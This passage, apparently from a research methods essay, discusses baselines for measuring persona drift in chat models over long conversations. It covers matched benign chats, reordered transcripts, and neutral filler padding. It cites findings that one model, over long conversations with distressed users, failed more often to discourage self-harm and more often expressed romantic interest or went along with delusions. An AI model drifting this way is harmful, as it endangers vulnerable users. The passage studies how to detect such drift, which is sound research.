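A chat on the same topic without distress supports a narrower claim. In one of Lu and colleagues' sample therapy topics, a graduate student feels paralysed by minor feedback from an advisor. The benign counterpart could be a student who wants help turning the same feedback into a list of revisions. The model may bring up feelings itself, so the screen has to cover its replies as well as the user's messages. If the topic contributes to drift, this baseline will include some of that drift, and subtracting it will understate the full effect.

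Another idea is to balance opposites so that they cancel out. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) shows why this can fail. Temkit asked 12 models yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, and measured their verdicts rather than their activations. Before each question, the models saw either no history or 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly split.

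The balanced history changed the share of "no" verdicts by about 10 percentage points on average, almost as much as the history of mostly "no" answers (11 points), which suggests that the majority answer wasn't all that mattered. The direction of the change is unclear because Temkit describes a shift towards "no", but the negative values of its bias score, as the paper defines it, mean fewer "no" verdicts. A follow-up that measured the probability of the first token also found that "yes" became more likely after both kinds of one-sided history.

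In another follow-up, Temkit replaced the balanced history with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. On 21 code-review items, the size of the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano, where it was no longer significant, and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the balanced history's effect therefore came from its being a series of judgements. Similarly, a balanced chat that alternates between despair and good cheer may not be neutral, because it is still emotional.

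The shift was already present after five turns and hardly grew by turn 50, although the balanced arm showed a small, significant trend. If activations behave similarly, an ordinary history would produce an early step in p followed by a plateau. The first turn has no history, so the change from turn one to turn T would include that step. Measuring the benign chats at several early turns would separate the step from any later slope.

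### Matching real transcripts

A researcher working with real users' chats can't ask the same person to have a second, uneventful conversation of a given length. The benign arm has to come from existing chats, which start and stop at inconvenient places.

Moore and colleagues faced this problem when they studied the effect of context. They used 589 conversation histories, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They added N earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of each history, replayed the result to GPT-5.4 and had a judge model score its reply. Some histories began too near the start of a conversation to have N messages before them. They therefore kept a history at depth N only if exactly N earlier messages were available, and used the original histories as the baseline at N = 0. Otherwise, the results for 400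 extra messages would have included histories with only 30.

The rule makes the depths accurate, but it selects for long conversations. People who send hundreds of messages may differ from people who stop after 40, and only the first group contributes to the deepest points. By 350 extra messages, two of the 16 behaviours under study had no samples left. Moore and colleagues therefore also ran a version with the same set of histories at every depth. This is safer for a drift curve because the context changes between points while the people whose chats are included stay the same.

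With 350 more messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Moore and colleagues also fitted a regression that included the share of earlier chatbot replies showing the same behaviour. For every 100 extra messages, relationship behaviours such as expressing romantic interest became about 6 percentage points more common, delusional behaviours became about 4 points more common, and discouraging harm became about 4 points less common. Changes in sycophancy and in facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero.

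Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's accumulated replies, but this doesn't show that length causes the effect. The extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so an additional 350 messages add more of the user's beliefs and distress as well as more text. The regression controls for one feature of the chatbot's replies and for nothing that the user wrote.

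A benign arm could separate the two. It would keep each history of about 20 messages but replace the N messages before it with N messages of the same token length from an ordinary chat, ideally from the same user to preserve that person's way of writing. The abrupt change of subject at the join could also affect p. To check for this, the researcher can join a different troubled conversation to the same history and see whether p moves there too.

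### What a gap between the arms means

A carefully matched benign conversation has nearly the same length, coherence and turn-taking as the chat it is compared with, but differs in topic, vocabulary, tone and user behaviour. Behaviour is the easiest difference to overlook. A user who believes the model is conscious may reject each cautious answer and push harder, while a programmer tries the suggested fix and reports the error message. These chats can put very different pressure on the model even if every message is matched for token count.

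If p falls further in the target chat than in the benign chats, length alone is a poor explanation, but any of the other differences could be responsible. Additional benign conditions can narrow these down. In one, a calm, agreeable user discusses the same topic, which preserves most of the vocabulary. In another, the user is still calm but disputes every answer, which also preserves some of the pressure. If p stays high with the agreeable user but falls with the argumentative one, pushback lowers p even without distress.

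## Reordering the turns of a transcript

Shuffling the turns of a transcript can test whether their order matters, for example whether a model that gives in when a user's demands escalate step by step would refuse if the same demands came in random order. A benign chat can't test this because it replaces the target's words.

### Two operations called shuffling

"Shuffling" can mean permuting the recorded projections without rerunning the model. It can also mean permuting the messages, running the model on the reordered transcript and computing new projections.

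Permuting the numbers is the simplest case of a time-series technique called surrogate data, which Theiler, Eubank and colleagues describe in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (1992). A researcher picks a null hypothesis, generates many artificial series that satisfy it, and computes the same statistic for each of them and for the real series. If the real value is unlike the artificial ones, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from a single distribution, the artificial series can be shuffled copies of the real one, because shuffling keeps the values but removes any relation between neighbours.

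In an invented chat, six replies project at 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4. Their mean is 7, and a straight line fitted to them has a slope of −1.26 per turn. The six values can be ordered in 720 ways, all with a mean of 7, and the slopes of these orders average zero. The original order falls at every turn, so it has the steepest downward slope of the 720, and a random shuffle has a 1 in 720 chance of producing it.

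Theiler and colleagues mostly use another measure, the number of standard deviations between the original and the average surrogate. The 720 slopes have a standard deviation of 0.57, so the original lies 2.2 standard deviations below their average. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value that low is about one in 75, nearly ten times the exact figure. Theiler and colleagues describe ranks as more robust, and ranks are easy to compute for a short chat.

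Permuting the numbers detects only a trend, whichever measure the researcher uses. A pure effect of length would produce a trend, and so would a user who grows steadily more distressed, even if the model ignored everything before the latest message. *Surrogate time series* points out that independence is seldom an interesting null hypothesis for a time series.

Replaying a reordered transcript tests more. In the original, the fifth reply may project low because of the message it answers or because it comes fifth, and nothing in the data can separate the two. Reordering puts the same message in other positions. Suppose that the six values arose in one of two ways:

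- Each value depends only on the message that the reply answers. A value then moves with its message, and replaying all 720 orders gives the same numbers as permuting the list.
- Each message lowers its own reply and all later ones. The projection would start at 10, the first message has no effect, the fourth lowers p by 2 and the other four lower it by 1 each.

| Cause of the fall | Average slope over 720 orders | Final value |
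|---|---|---|
| Own message only | 0 | any of the six, 7 on average |
| Messages accumulate | −1.00 | always 4 |

If the effects of the distressing messages accumulate, the fall still occurs after reordering, because the messages are much alike and each new one adds to the effect of the rest. The original order has the steepest fall in both cases, so its rank among the replayed orders can't distinguish them, but the average slope can.

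The difference between the target chat and a shuffled baseline is easy to misread. A large gap from a benign chat suggests that content drives the drift, but a large gap from a shuffled transcript may only mean that each reply reflects the message it answers and that the user happened to send the worst messages last. A small gap from a shuffled transcript means that p falls whatever the order. Either accumulated content or length could cause this, since every reordered transcript is as long as the original, so benign chats are still needed to separate the two.

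A slope near zero after reordering also has two possible explanations. The sixth reply may project at 4 wherever it appears, or it may project at 4 only after a particular sequence of turns and at 9 without it. The average slope can be flat in both cases, so the researcher should also compare each reply's projections at different positions. Because the text of a replayed reply never changes, any difference between its projections at turn six and turn one must come from what precedes it.

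### Choosing what to move

The unit of reordering determines how much sense the new transcript makes. In a chat, a reply answers the user's message, and the user's next message reacts to that reply. The table shows how reordering affects both kinds of link in a chat of 15 turns, which has 14 links between a reply and the next user message.

| Unit | Reply follows the message it answers | User message follows the reply it reacts to | Possible orders |
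|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | rarely | rarely | about 3 × 10³² |
| User messages and replies, shuffled separately | rarely | rarely | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| User–reply pairs | always | rarely | about 1.3 trillion |
| Blocks of three pairs | always | at least 10 of 14 | 120 |
| Blocks of five pairs | always | at least 12 of 14 | 6 |

Some chat templates, including Gemma 2's, raise an error when roles don't alternate, which rules out most ways of reordering individual messages. Shuffling the user's messages and the model's replies separately keeps the roles alternating, but the replies no longer answer the messages before them.

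Shuffling only the user's queries damages a dialogue much more than moving whole query-reply pairs, according to Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*. They reordered 10,000 training dialogues in several ways and scored how consistently the dialogues carried entities, such as names and products, from turn to turn. In the fifth of the dialogues that relied most on earlier turns, the score was 0.614 before reordering. It fell to 0.602 when they swapped neighbouring pairs, to between 0.603 and 0.606 when they moved blocks, and to 0.560 when they shuffled only the user's queries. The last drop is more than four times as large as the drop from swapping pairs. The scores measure text, not activations, and count only entities, so they would not fall if a user thanked the model for advice it had not yet given.

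Pairs are therefore the starting point, but moving them can separate a message from what it refers to. One user message in Lu and colleagues' chats begins "Option 3 is closest". If its pair moves to the second turn, the model reads a reply about options that nobody has listed. A user's complaint that the model is "still hedging" has the same problem, because it assumes earlier evasions. Messages that depend on earlier turns may matter most for drift, and they are also the hardest to move.

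Blocks preserve more of these references, and comparing several block sizes can show how far back the relevant history goes. The idea comes from brain imaging. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes experiments in which people listened to a story and to versions with its paragraphs or words reordered. Activity in early auditory areas was similar across listeners in every version, but in higher areas it was similar only when paragraphs stayed whole. *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech* applies the method to music cut into sections, phrases and measures. It defines a brain area's temporal receptive window as the length of time before a response during which input can still affect that response.

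A drift study could look for the equivalent in a model. If replies regain their original projections once blocks reach three pairs, the history that matters is probably about three pairs long. The block sizes should nest, so that every cut in the coarsely scrambled version is also a cut in the finely scrambled one, as in one story from *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*. Blocks of three and five pairs don't nest, because the first have cuts after pairs 3, 6, 9 and 12 and the second after pairs 5 and 10. A chat of 16 pairs is more convenient, since blocks of one, two, four and eight pairs all nest.

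Both ends of the transcript are better left in place. The opening message usually reads like an opening, and attention sinks tend to form at the first tokens. Any system prompt should stay at the start too. Fixing the last exchange gives the cleanest single comparison that reordering allows, because the same reply then follows the same messages, at the same total length, in a different order.

Keeping the first exchange in place changes the expected slope. In the invented chat, the value of 10 would always come first, so the average slope would be −0.51 even if every reply depended only on its own message. Fitting the slope only to the turns that are shuffled makes the expected slope zero again.

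Reordering also changes the running token count. In *Constrained randomization of time series data*, Schreiber defines a penalty for breaking a constraint and searches for permutations that minimise it. For a chat, the penalty could be the gap in running token count between the original and reordered transcripts at each turn where the researcher measures p. Swapping only pairs of similar length is simpler and gives much the same result.

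A substitute message can match the original's length and still not fit the conversation around it. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measured how much each message in a conversation helps to predict the next one, once the preceding message is known. They then replaced each message with one from another turn of the same conversation and left its neighbours alone. The median of their measure fell by 87% when the substitute had a similar length, by 90% when it also differed in meaning, and by 92% when it came from a nearby part of the conversation and had originally followed a similar message. They analysed text from only three long chats with AI assistants and eight exchanges between models, but the result suggests that even a carefully constrained reordering breaks most of the connection between one message and the next.

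### How many reorderings

A single reordering can mislead. *Narrative thinking lingers in spontaneous thought* shuffled the sentences of a story once and gave every participant in that condition the same version, so the effects it found may be partly due to that particular order. Language models make it easier to test many orders. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a simulated version of the scrambled-story experiment that used 100 scrambled copies of one story.

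Replaying a transcript once gives the projection of every reply in it, so 100 reorderings require 100 passes through the model. If each value in the invented chat depends only on its own message, the slope of one random order can be anywhere from −1.26 to +1.26. The standard error of the average slope is 0.13 for 20 orders and 0.06 for 100. More orders of the same chat give no information about other chats, so after about 100 it is better to add transcripts.

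Larger blocks allow fewer possible orders. If a chat is split into five blocks and the first and last stay in place, the other three can be arranged in six ways, including the original order. The original could then rank lowest by chance one time in six, so a study with large blocks has to combine results from many chats.

Rotation moves the later part of a chat to the front, so nearly every message keeps its neighbours. But a 15-turn chat has only 14 rotations besides the original, and tests built on shifts of this kind can be unreliable for short series. In simulations by Hafez and colleagues, the false-alarm rate rose to 22% with 23 transitions, when it should have been 5%. The small-shuffle surrogate, covered by Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, moves each item only a short distance, which disturbs local order but leaves a slow trend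 almost intact. In a chat, distress still rises from beginning to end, but the individual steps change places.

### Why a fixed probe question gives a different answer

All of this assumes that the researcher measures p on the transcript's own replies. If every reordered transcript instead ends with the same probe question and supplied answer, measuring p there can't show whether it depends only on the latest message or on the accumulated effect of all the messages. Both accounts predict the same value for every order, the first because the probe always comes last, and the second because the model has read the same messages by the end.

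Running the same probe in an otherwise empty context distinguishes the two cases. If the model retains nothing from earlier turns, the projection would be the same in both contexts. In the accumulating version of the invented chat, the projection would be 6 points higher than in the empty context, provided that the effect carries over to an unrelated question.

A difference between orders at the final probe is evidence only that the order itself has an effect. The simplest explanation is recency. If the effect of a message halves with each later turn, a message that lowers p by 2 when it comes last in six turns lowers it by only 0.06 when it comes first. Keeping the last few exchanges in place while shuffling the rest removes most of this effect, and any difference that remains is better evidence of build-up. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled and intact coding sessions made answers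 to their probes less assistant-like by about the same amount, although they scored text rather than activations.

### What the latest user message predicts

A regression by Lu and colleagues gives the best clue to how projections onto the Assistant Axis would change if turns were reordered. The latest user message explained much of the variance in the next reply's projection (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the variance in the projection's change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). For each target model, they used a small separate model to convert 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are vectors that represent the messages' meaning. They then fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small.

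Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. If so, a reply should keep most of its projection when it and the message before it are moved together, and the average curve of a reordered therapy chat should be much flatter than the original. History, chance and whatever the embeddings miss would account for the remaining 23% to 47% of the variance.

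The low figure for changes may look like evidence against this, but a model with no memory could produce it. Scale the total variance to 1, let V be the share due to the latest message, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. If the unexplained part is independent from turn to turn, the latest message's effect explains this share of the variance in changes:

R² = V(1 − ρ)² / [2V(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − V)].

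With V = 0.65 and unrelated messages (ρ = 0), the result is about 0.33. With ρ = 0.55, it is 0.10, which matches the reported figure. The result is lower because the change depends on two messages, and when they are similar, the latest one predicts little of the difference between them. A correlation of 0.55 is plausible because users usually stay on one subject.

The two figures also fit a model in which the drift comes entirely from the conversation history. If p fell by exactly 1 per turn because messages accumulate, while the user's wording grew darker at a steady pace, the wording would predict the level of p perfectly despite having no effect on it. The wording could not predict the changes in p, because they would all be the same. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation before it, which is why the regression can't rule out effects of history.

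The regression also pools all four kinds of conversation. An embedding can easily distinguish a request to fix code from a confession of loneliness, and the average projection differs between those chats, so part of the high R² may reflect differences between domains rather than movement within a chat. Fitting the regression within each conversation would address that, but only replaying transcripts with their turns reordered would separate what a user says from when they say it.

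### Shuffled histories in dialogue models

Researchers have shuffled dialogue histories since before chat assistants were common, mainly to find out whether models used the history at all. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained small models on ordinary dialogues and perturbed the histories at test time. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the correct reply. The table gives their results for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations.

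| Model | Perplexity, intact history | Increase, shuffled | Increase, reversed | Increase, last utterance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 29.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Transformer | 28.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Removing most of the history raised the transformer's perplexity four times as much as shuffling it did. The transformer used the content of earlier turns but made little use of their order. On scripted restaurant bookings, shuffling raised the recurrent networks' perplexity from almost 1 to over 40, but the transformer's by only 0.4.

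Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) studied activations more directly in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*. They trained some models on ordered dialogues and others on shuffled ones, then trained classifiers on the models' internal states for eight tasks. Average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the ordered and shuffled conditions, and they concluded that the models made poor use of dialogue structure.

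The average obscures a difference between tasks that matters for drift. Accuracy at recognising sentiment in multi-turn dialogues was 2.5 to 6.8 points lower after shuffled training in all six comparisons of architecture and size, while accuracy at recognising a conversation's topic never fell. One task out of eight may stand out partly by luck, but emotional tone plausibly depends more on sequence than topic does.

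Both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards. Sankar and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer, and the largest models that Saleh and colleagues trained had about 70 million parameters. Current models can follow references across thousands of tokens and are almost certainly more sensitive to order, so these results are more useful as a guide to method than as a prediction of how current models will respond to shuffling.

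### When incoherence moves the activations

The main objection to shuffling a transcript is that it also makes the conversation strange, and the strangeness may itself move p in a direction that is hard to guess. The model might fall back on its default manner, or it might respond as if the transcript were surreal fiction and move away from the assistant end.

Shuffling doesn't always produce nonsense, however. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) shuffled 967 dialogues and compared the average surprisal per token before and after. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. The shuffled version had the higher average in 96% of cases with GPT-2 and in 86% with DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on online discussions. They then shuffled only what came before the last utterance and compared surprisal on that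 utterance alone. The figures dropped to 72% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. When they read the transcripts, they found that the last utterance sometimes followed just as naturally from its new neighbour.

Incoherence may therefore distort a comparison on a fixed last reply less than it distorts a curve through all the replies. The two models had only 117 and 345 million parameters, and an incoherent history may affect larger models more.

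The model under study can supply the same check. Replaying a transcript also gives the probability of every token, so the researcher can compute the surprisal of each reply in its old and new positions. If p moves only in replies whose surprisal rises sharply, incoherence is a likely cause. If p moves as much in replies that fit their new positions well, order is a better explanation. But surprisal can also rise in a coherent reply. A mystical reply at turn two is surprising because nothing has led up to it, and the experiment removes that build-up on purpose. Discarding every reordering with high surprisal could therefore remove the effect of order along with the incoherence. A judge model that looks only for broken references and unanswered questions would be a useful second check.

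Larger blocks reduce the number of joins and make it possible to examine each one separately. With blocks of five pairs, the first reply after a join follows an abrupt change, while the fifth follows four coherent exchanges. A shift in p that appears at the join and disappears by the fifth reply looks like a reaction to the abrupt change.

The strongest remedy is to shuffle benign chats in the same way. As an invented example, suppose that p changes by −6 in an intact target chat and by −4 after shuffling, which suggests that the original order accounts for −2. In a benign chat, p changes by −0.5 when intact and by −1.5 after shuffling, so shuffling alone lowers p by 1. Without that penalty, the shuffled target would have changed by −3. The corrected effect of order is therefore −6 − (−3) = −3, a third of which had been hidden by incoherence.

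This correction assumes that scrambling disrupts both kinds of chat equally. It may not, because a debugging session full of references to earlier code is probably disrupted more than a series of separate complaints about work. The assumption is safer if scrambling raises the surprisal of the chosen benign chats about as much as it raises the target's.

A researcher who writes the user's messages can avoid much of the problem by making each one self-contained, so that any order reads naturally. The replies must be self-contained too, so the researcher has the model answer each message with no history, then replays the whole chat. This design excludes the odd replies that a model writes only after it has started to drift. It can therefore test whether the effects of a series of disclosures accumulate, but not escalation in which the user and model push each other further.

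## Padding the context with neutral text

Padding a chat with filler shows how far the projection p moves when the text gets longer but gains almost no content. Filler is the easiest baseline to produce, but the result depends on where the filler is placed and what it contains.

### Three places for filler

Filler can go before the conversation, between its turns, or in place of its messages. The table shows what happens when a researcher uses 5,000 tokens of filler in a chat that has five 1,000-token exchanges and ends with a fixed probe question.

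| Placement | Tokens before the probe | From end of first exchange to probe | From end of last exchange to probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Before the conversation | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| After every exchange | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| In place of all messages | 5,000 | no exchange left | no exchange left |

With filler in front, the conversation stays as close to the probe as before, so any change in p comes from the extra text. Filler between the turns also pushes the messages away from the probe, so p may change because the early messages lose influence. Only the last placement gives a null conversation as long as the target. Filler in front or between the turns is more useful for lengthening a short chat, for example to pad the first five turns of a conversation to the length of all fifteen.

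Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so filler placed before a conversation has the same activations whatever conversation follows. Filler placed between turns can attend to the earlier messages, so its activations can reflect their content.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) show in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler tokens can carry information about the question before them. They gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and made it answer without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when they put 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. They then copied the keys and values (the vectors that attention reads) at the filler positions from the run for one question into the run for another. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the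 candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler before the question gave no benefit. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found much the same with Claude Opus 4.5. Filler raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points when it came after a multiplication question, but by only 1.6 when it came before. A drift study should therefore not put filler between the probe question and the token where it reads the activation, because the model may use the filler to work on the question.

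### Why no filler is empty

A language model learns to predict the next token, and any text in its context affects that prediction. A count that has reached 50 probably continues with 51, and lorem ipsum probably continues with more mock Latin. Filler is also evidence about what kind of document the context is, which could affect the character the model adopts.

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 fillers, adjusting each to about the same number of tokens, as counted by the model's own tokenizer. The table gives some results for Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplication, with ten worked examples in the prompt and about 100 tokens of filler. Without filler, the model's accuracy was 90.6%.

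| Filler | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Alphabet | −16.3 |
| The word "pause" repeated | −78.9 |
| Lorem ipsum | −89.9 |
| Names of animals | −90.6 |

With the word-based fillers, the model often abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. Other models reacted far less, and the scores measure arithmetic rather than projections onto the Assistant Axis. But a filler that can change how a model answers could plausibly also change its position on that axis.

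Baherwani and colleagues also traced a difference between two fillers to the model's activations. When Qwen3-235B counted variables in code, animal names as filler improved its accuracy more than Fibonacci numbers did. They copied residual-stream activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. This recovered over 90% of the accuracy difference in the layers they tested up to layer 30, but none from layer 70 on.

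The four kinds of filler most relevant to drift studies each bring something of their own.

| Filler | What it removes | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Lorem ipsum | topic, argument, emotion | placeholder text in an odd language |
| One phrase repeated | new information after the first copy | a strong repeating pattern |
| Varied neutral prose | conversation and repetition | a subject, a genre and an author's tone |
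| Short acknowledgements inside real turn markers | topic and most of the length | a record of curt replies |

Varied prose is usually the safest filler at any length, but its tone matters. Office memos could move p towards the assistant end of the axis, near roles such as consultant and analyst, and literary essays could move it the other way. Acknowledgements preserve the roles and the number of turns, but after ten curt replies in its own turns, a model may make its next reply just as curt.

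Repetition has the clearest known effect on activations. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, fed five models sequences of 64 copies of a single token, with no start-of-text token. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed massive activations, a few entries far larger than the rest of the vector. These usually occur at the first token. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If the value vectors are all identical, the weights don't change the average, so each token gets the output it would have got at the start of a text. In two of the models, the effect was weaker and depended more on which token was repeated.

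Filler that repeats a single word might enlarge the activations, even inside a chat, which could shift a drift curve for reasons unrelated to persona. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 2's first attention layer could not distinguish 500 copies of a word, after a start token and a short prefix, from that word on its own. One different token was enough to make the effect subside at later positions, so a looped paragraph, with its many different words, may not trigger it.

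### A drift result that came from looped padding

In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) reported an apparent case of identity drift and then traced it to the padding. Tanner studied one agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its character, and measured its replies rather than its activations. After filling the context with neutral bureaucratic text, Tanner asked the agent to prove that it had an identity, give a status update, and explain what persists between sessions. Tanner collected 50 replies to each question and compared their first ten tokens.

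The distance between two questions is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their sets of openings. It is 0 if the openings have the same distribution and reaches its maximum, √(ln 2) ≈ 0.8326, if the sets have no opening in common. Tanner then combined the three distances into a quantity called magnitude, roughly the effective number of distinct points. When all three distances equal d, it is

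magnitude = 3 / (1 + 2e^(−d)).

This gives 1 when the points coincide and 1.6044 when all three distances are at their maximum.

| Padding | Approximate context length (tokens) | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 1.6044 |
| One text looped | 143,000 | 1.5875 |
| One text looped | 259,000 | 1.5888 |
| Varied text | up to 150,000 | 1.6044 |

With looped text, the distances fell by only about 1%, but the 95% confidence intervals at both lengths had an upper bound of 1.6023, just below the starting value. Tanner first took this for an early stage of drift. With varied text, all the distances stayed at their maximum to eight decimal places, so Tanner concluded that the repetition had caused the contraction.

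That conclusion is reasonable, but the flat result with varied text is weak evidence that the agent's identity was stable. The magnitude started at its highest possible value and would fall only if different questions began to get the same opening. Claude without the character description also scored 1.6044, so the agent could have lost its whole character without any change in the magnitude.

The contraction came from a few replies. If a share s of the replies to each of two questions has the same openings in the same proportions, and the rest have no openings in common, the distance is √((1 − s) · ln 2). The smallest distance in the looped condition was 0.7932, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.09, or four or five replies out of 50.

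Tanner has not repeated two other results with varied padding. At about 155,000 tokens of looped context, the agent began its replies to two of the questions with "This" instead of "I", as Claude did without the description. At about 280,000 tokens, the variety of its openings to the status question, measured as entropy, fell by 54%. Either result could be a real effect of length or another product of the loop. The varied padding also did not extend to the longest context. These findings come from one author's work on a single agent, so we do not know how common the artifact is.

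In a drift study, an artifact like this can hide real drift. Suppose that p falls by 2 in the target chat, that length alone would lower it by 0.2, and that looped filler lowers it by 1. Subtracting the change in the filler arm leaves a drift of −1, whereas subtracting only the effect of length would leave −1.8.

### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged."

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced models' earlier replies with filler to test whether those replies affect later performance. They gave five models tasks such as coding and arithmetic, with the instructions spread over several user messages. They then kept the user messages in each conversation, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

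The replacement also made the context much shorter, which could have explained the gain. Li and colleagues therefore added a version that repeated "Acknowledged." until it had as many words as the original reply. They chose 300 conversations for this test in advance, and 264 gave usable results in all three conditions.

| Comparison | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short replacement minus original | +.069 | .024 to .115 |
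| Length-matched replacement minus original | +.068 | .027 to .110 |
| Length-matched minus short | −.001 | −.039 to .035 |

Shortening is therefore a poor explanation for the average gain. However, the last interval includes length effects more than half as large as the gain, in either direction, and an average near zero can hide opposite effects in different tasks. The replacements themselves had opposite effects in the larger set, where the short version raised scores by .223 on function-calling tasks and lowered them by .133 on code.

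The length match is also approximate, because Li and colleagues counted words separated by spaces, not tokens. A line of code without spaces counts as one word, however many tokens it contains, and "Acknowledged." may take several tokens. If it takes three, the replacement for a 200-word reply has 600 tokens, twice as many as prose with 1.5 tokens per word. The long version also repeats a single word, which Tanner's result gives reason to avoid. The repetition's effect on the score could have cancelled an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge both the word count and the regular pattern as limitations.

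They also examined the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, making this one of the few filler studies with evidence from activations. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model regenerate all the later ones. At every layer, they read the activation on the last content token of each later user message. These messages were the same in both versions of the chat, so they served as fixed probes. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity between the two activations, averaged over the later messages.

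Replacements that improved the final score changed these activations slightly more than replacements that left the score unchanged. Within the same conversation, the difference averaged 0.0034, with a 95% interval of 0.0012 to 0.0057, over 193 pairs from 46 conversations. When Li and colleagues pooled all tasks, the difference had the opposite sign, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks.

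To test whether the changed activations affected the output, they next restored the original activation at one layer, at the last user message, and checked whether the gain shrank. On tasks that turn tables into text, two sets of conversations gave moderately similar patterns across the 40 layers (a correlation of .456). In the second set, however, the intervals for the layers they had chosen in advance included zero. Results for other internal measures, such as attention to the replaced reply, varied by task.

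This supports the premise behind a filler arm, that changing old replies alters activations on later, unchanged text. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the internal analysis used only the short replacement "Acknowledged." Cosine similarity also registers movement in any direction, so a difference doesn't imply a shift along the Assistant Axis. A closer test would measure p on the same user messages after short and token-matched replacements. Any difference in p would come from either the added length or the repetition, and a third version with varied text could distinguish the two.

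### Blank and masked tokens

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added length without content in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of spaces between them. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both lost accuracy on every task. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% with Llama and 17% with Mistral when the spaces came before the evidence, leaving the evidence next to the question.

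Du and colleagues then masked the extra tokens, so the model could not attend to them but they still took up positions in the context. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was 7.9 to 50 percentage points lower, depending on the task and model. They concluded that length alone reduces performance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives a good reason to doubt that length causes the drop in accuracy when filler is masked. Masking leaves a long gap between positions, which models don't encounter in training. Liu hid a four-digit code in contexts of about 32,000 tokens and tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B could recall it. Across three kinds of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. If length were the cause, visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

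Masked tokens test almost nothing when placed at the start of a context. In models with rotary encoding, they have no effect there because the distances between the real tokens stay the same. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that changing this padding altered no labels in 29,463 comparisons for each text classifier with rotary encoding.

Spaces are not neutral either. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same small Qwen model scored 59.1% with no filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. It scored 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of spaces, though about 2,000 tokens of spaces had not caused a similar drop. Liu recommends visible neutral text at the same positions as a control for any claim about length. The advice also makes sense for drift studies, though the retrieval experiments used only one artificial task and models of up to 3 billion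 parameters.

Liu's other finding limits what even good filler can show. Statements in the same format as the hidden code, some of which gave it a different value, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths where neutral text did almost no harm. Softmax attention explains how this can happen. If the relevant token has score s and the others have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its weight is

a = e^s / (e^s + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

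If 10,000 filler tokens each score 10 below the relevant token's score s, together they add only 0.45 · e^s to the softmax denominator, and the relevant token's weight drops from 1 to 0.69. On its own, one other token with score s would reduce that weight to 0.5.

Later messages in a real chat resemble the earlier ones far more than lorem ipsum does. Filler may therefore weaken the influence of an early message less than an ordinary conversation of the same length would. A benign chat is the better baseline for measuring this loss of influence.

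### Checks on a filler baseline

A good default is to replace each message with varied neutral prose of the same token length, keep the original turn markers, and use different passages in each run. Four checks can show whether a change in p comes from length or from the filler itself.

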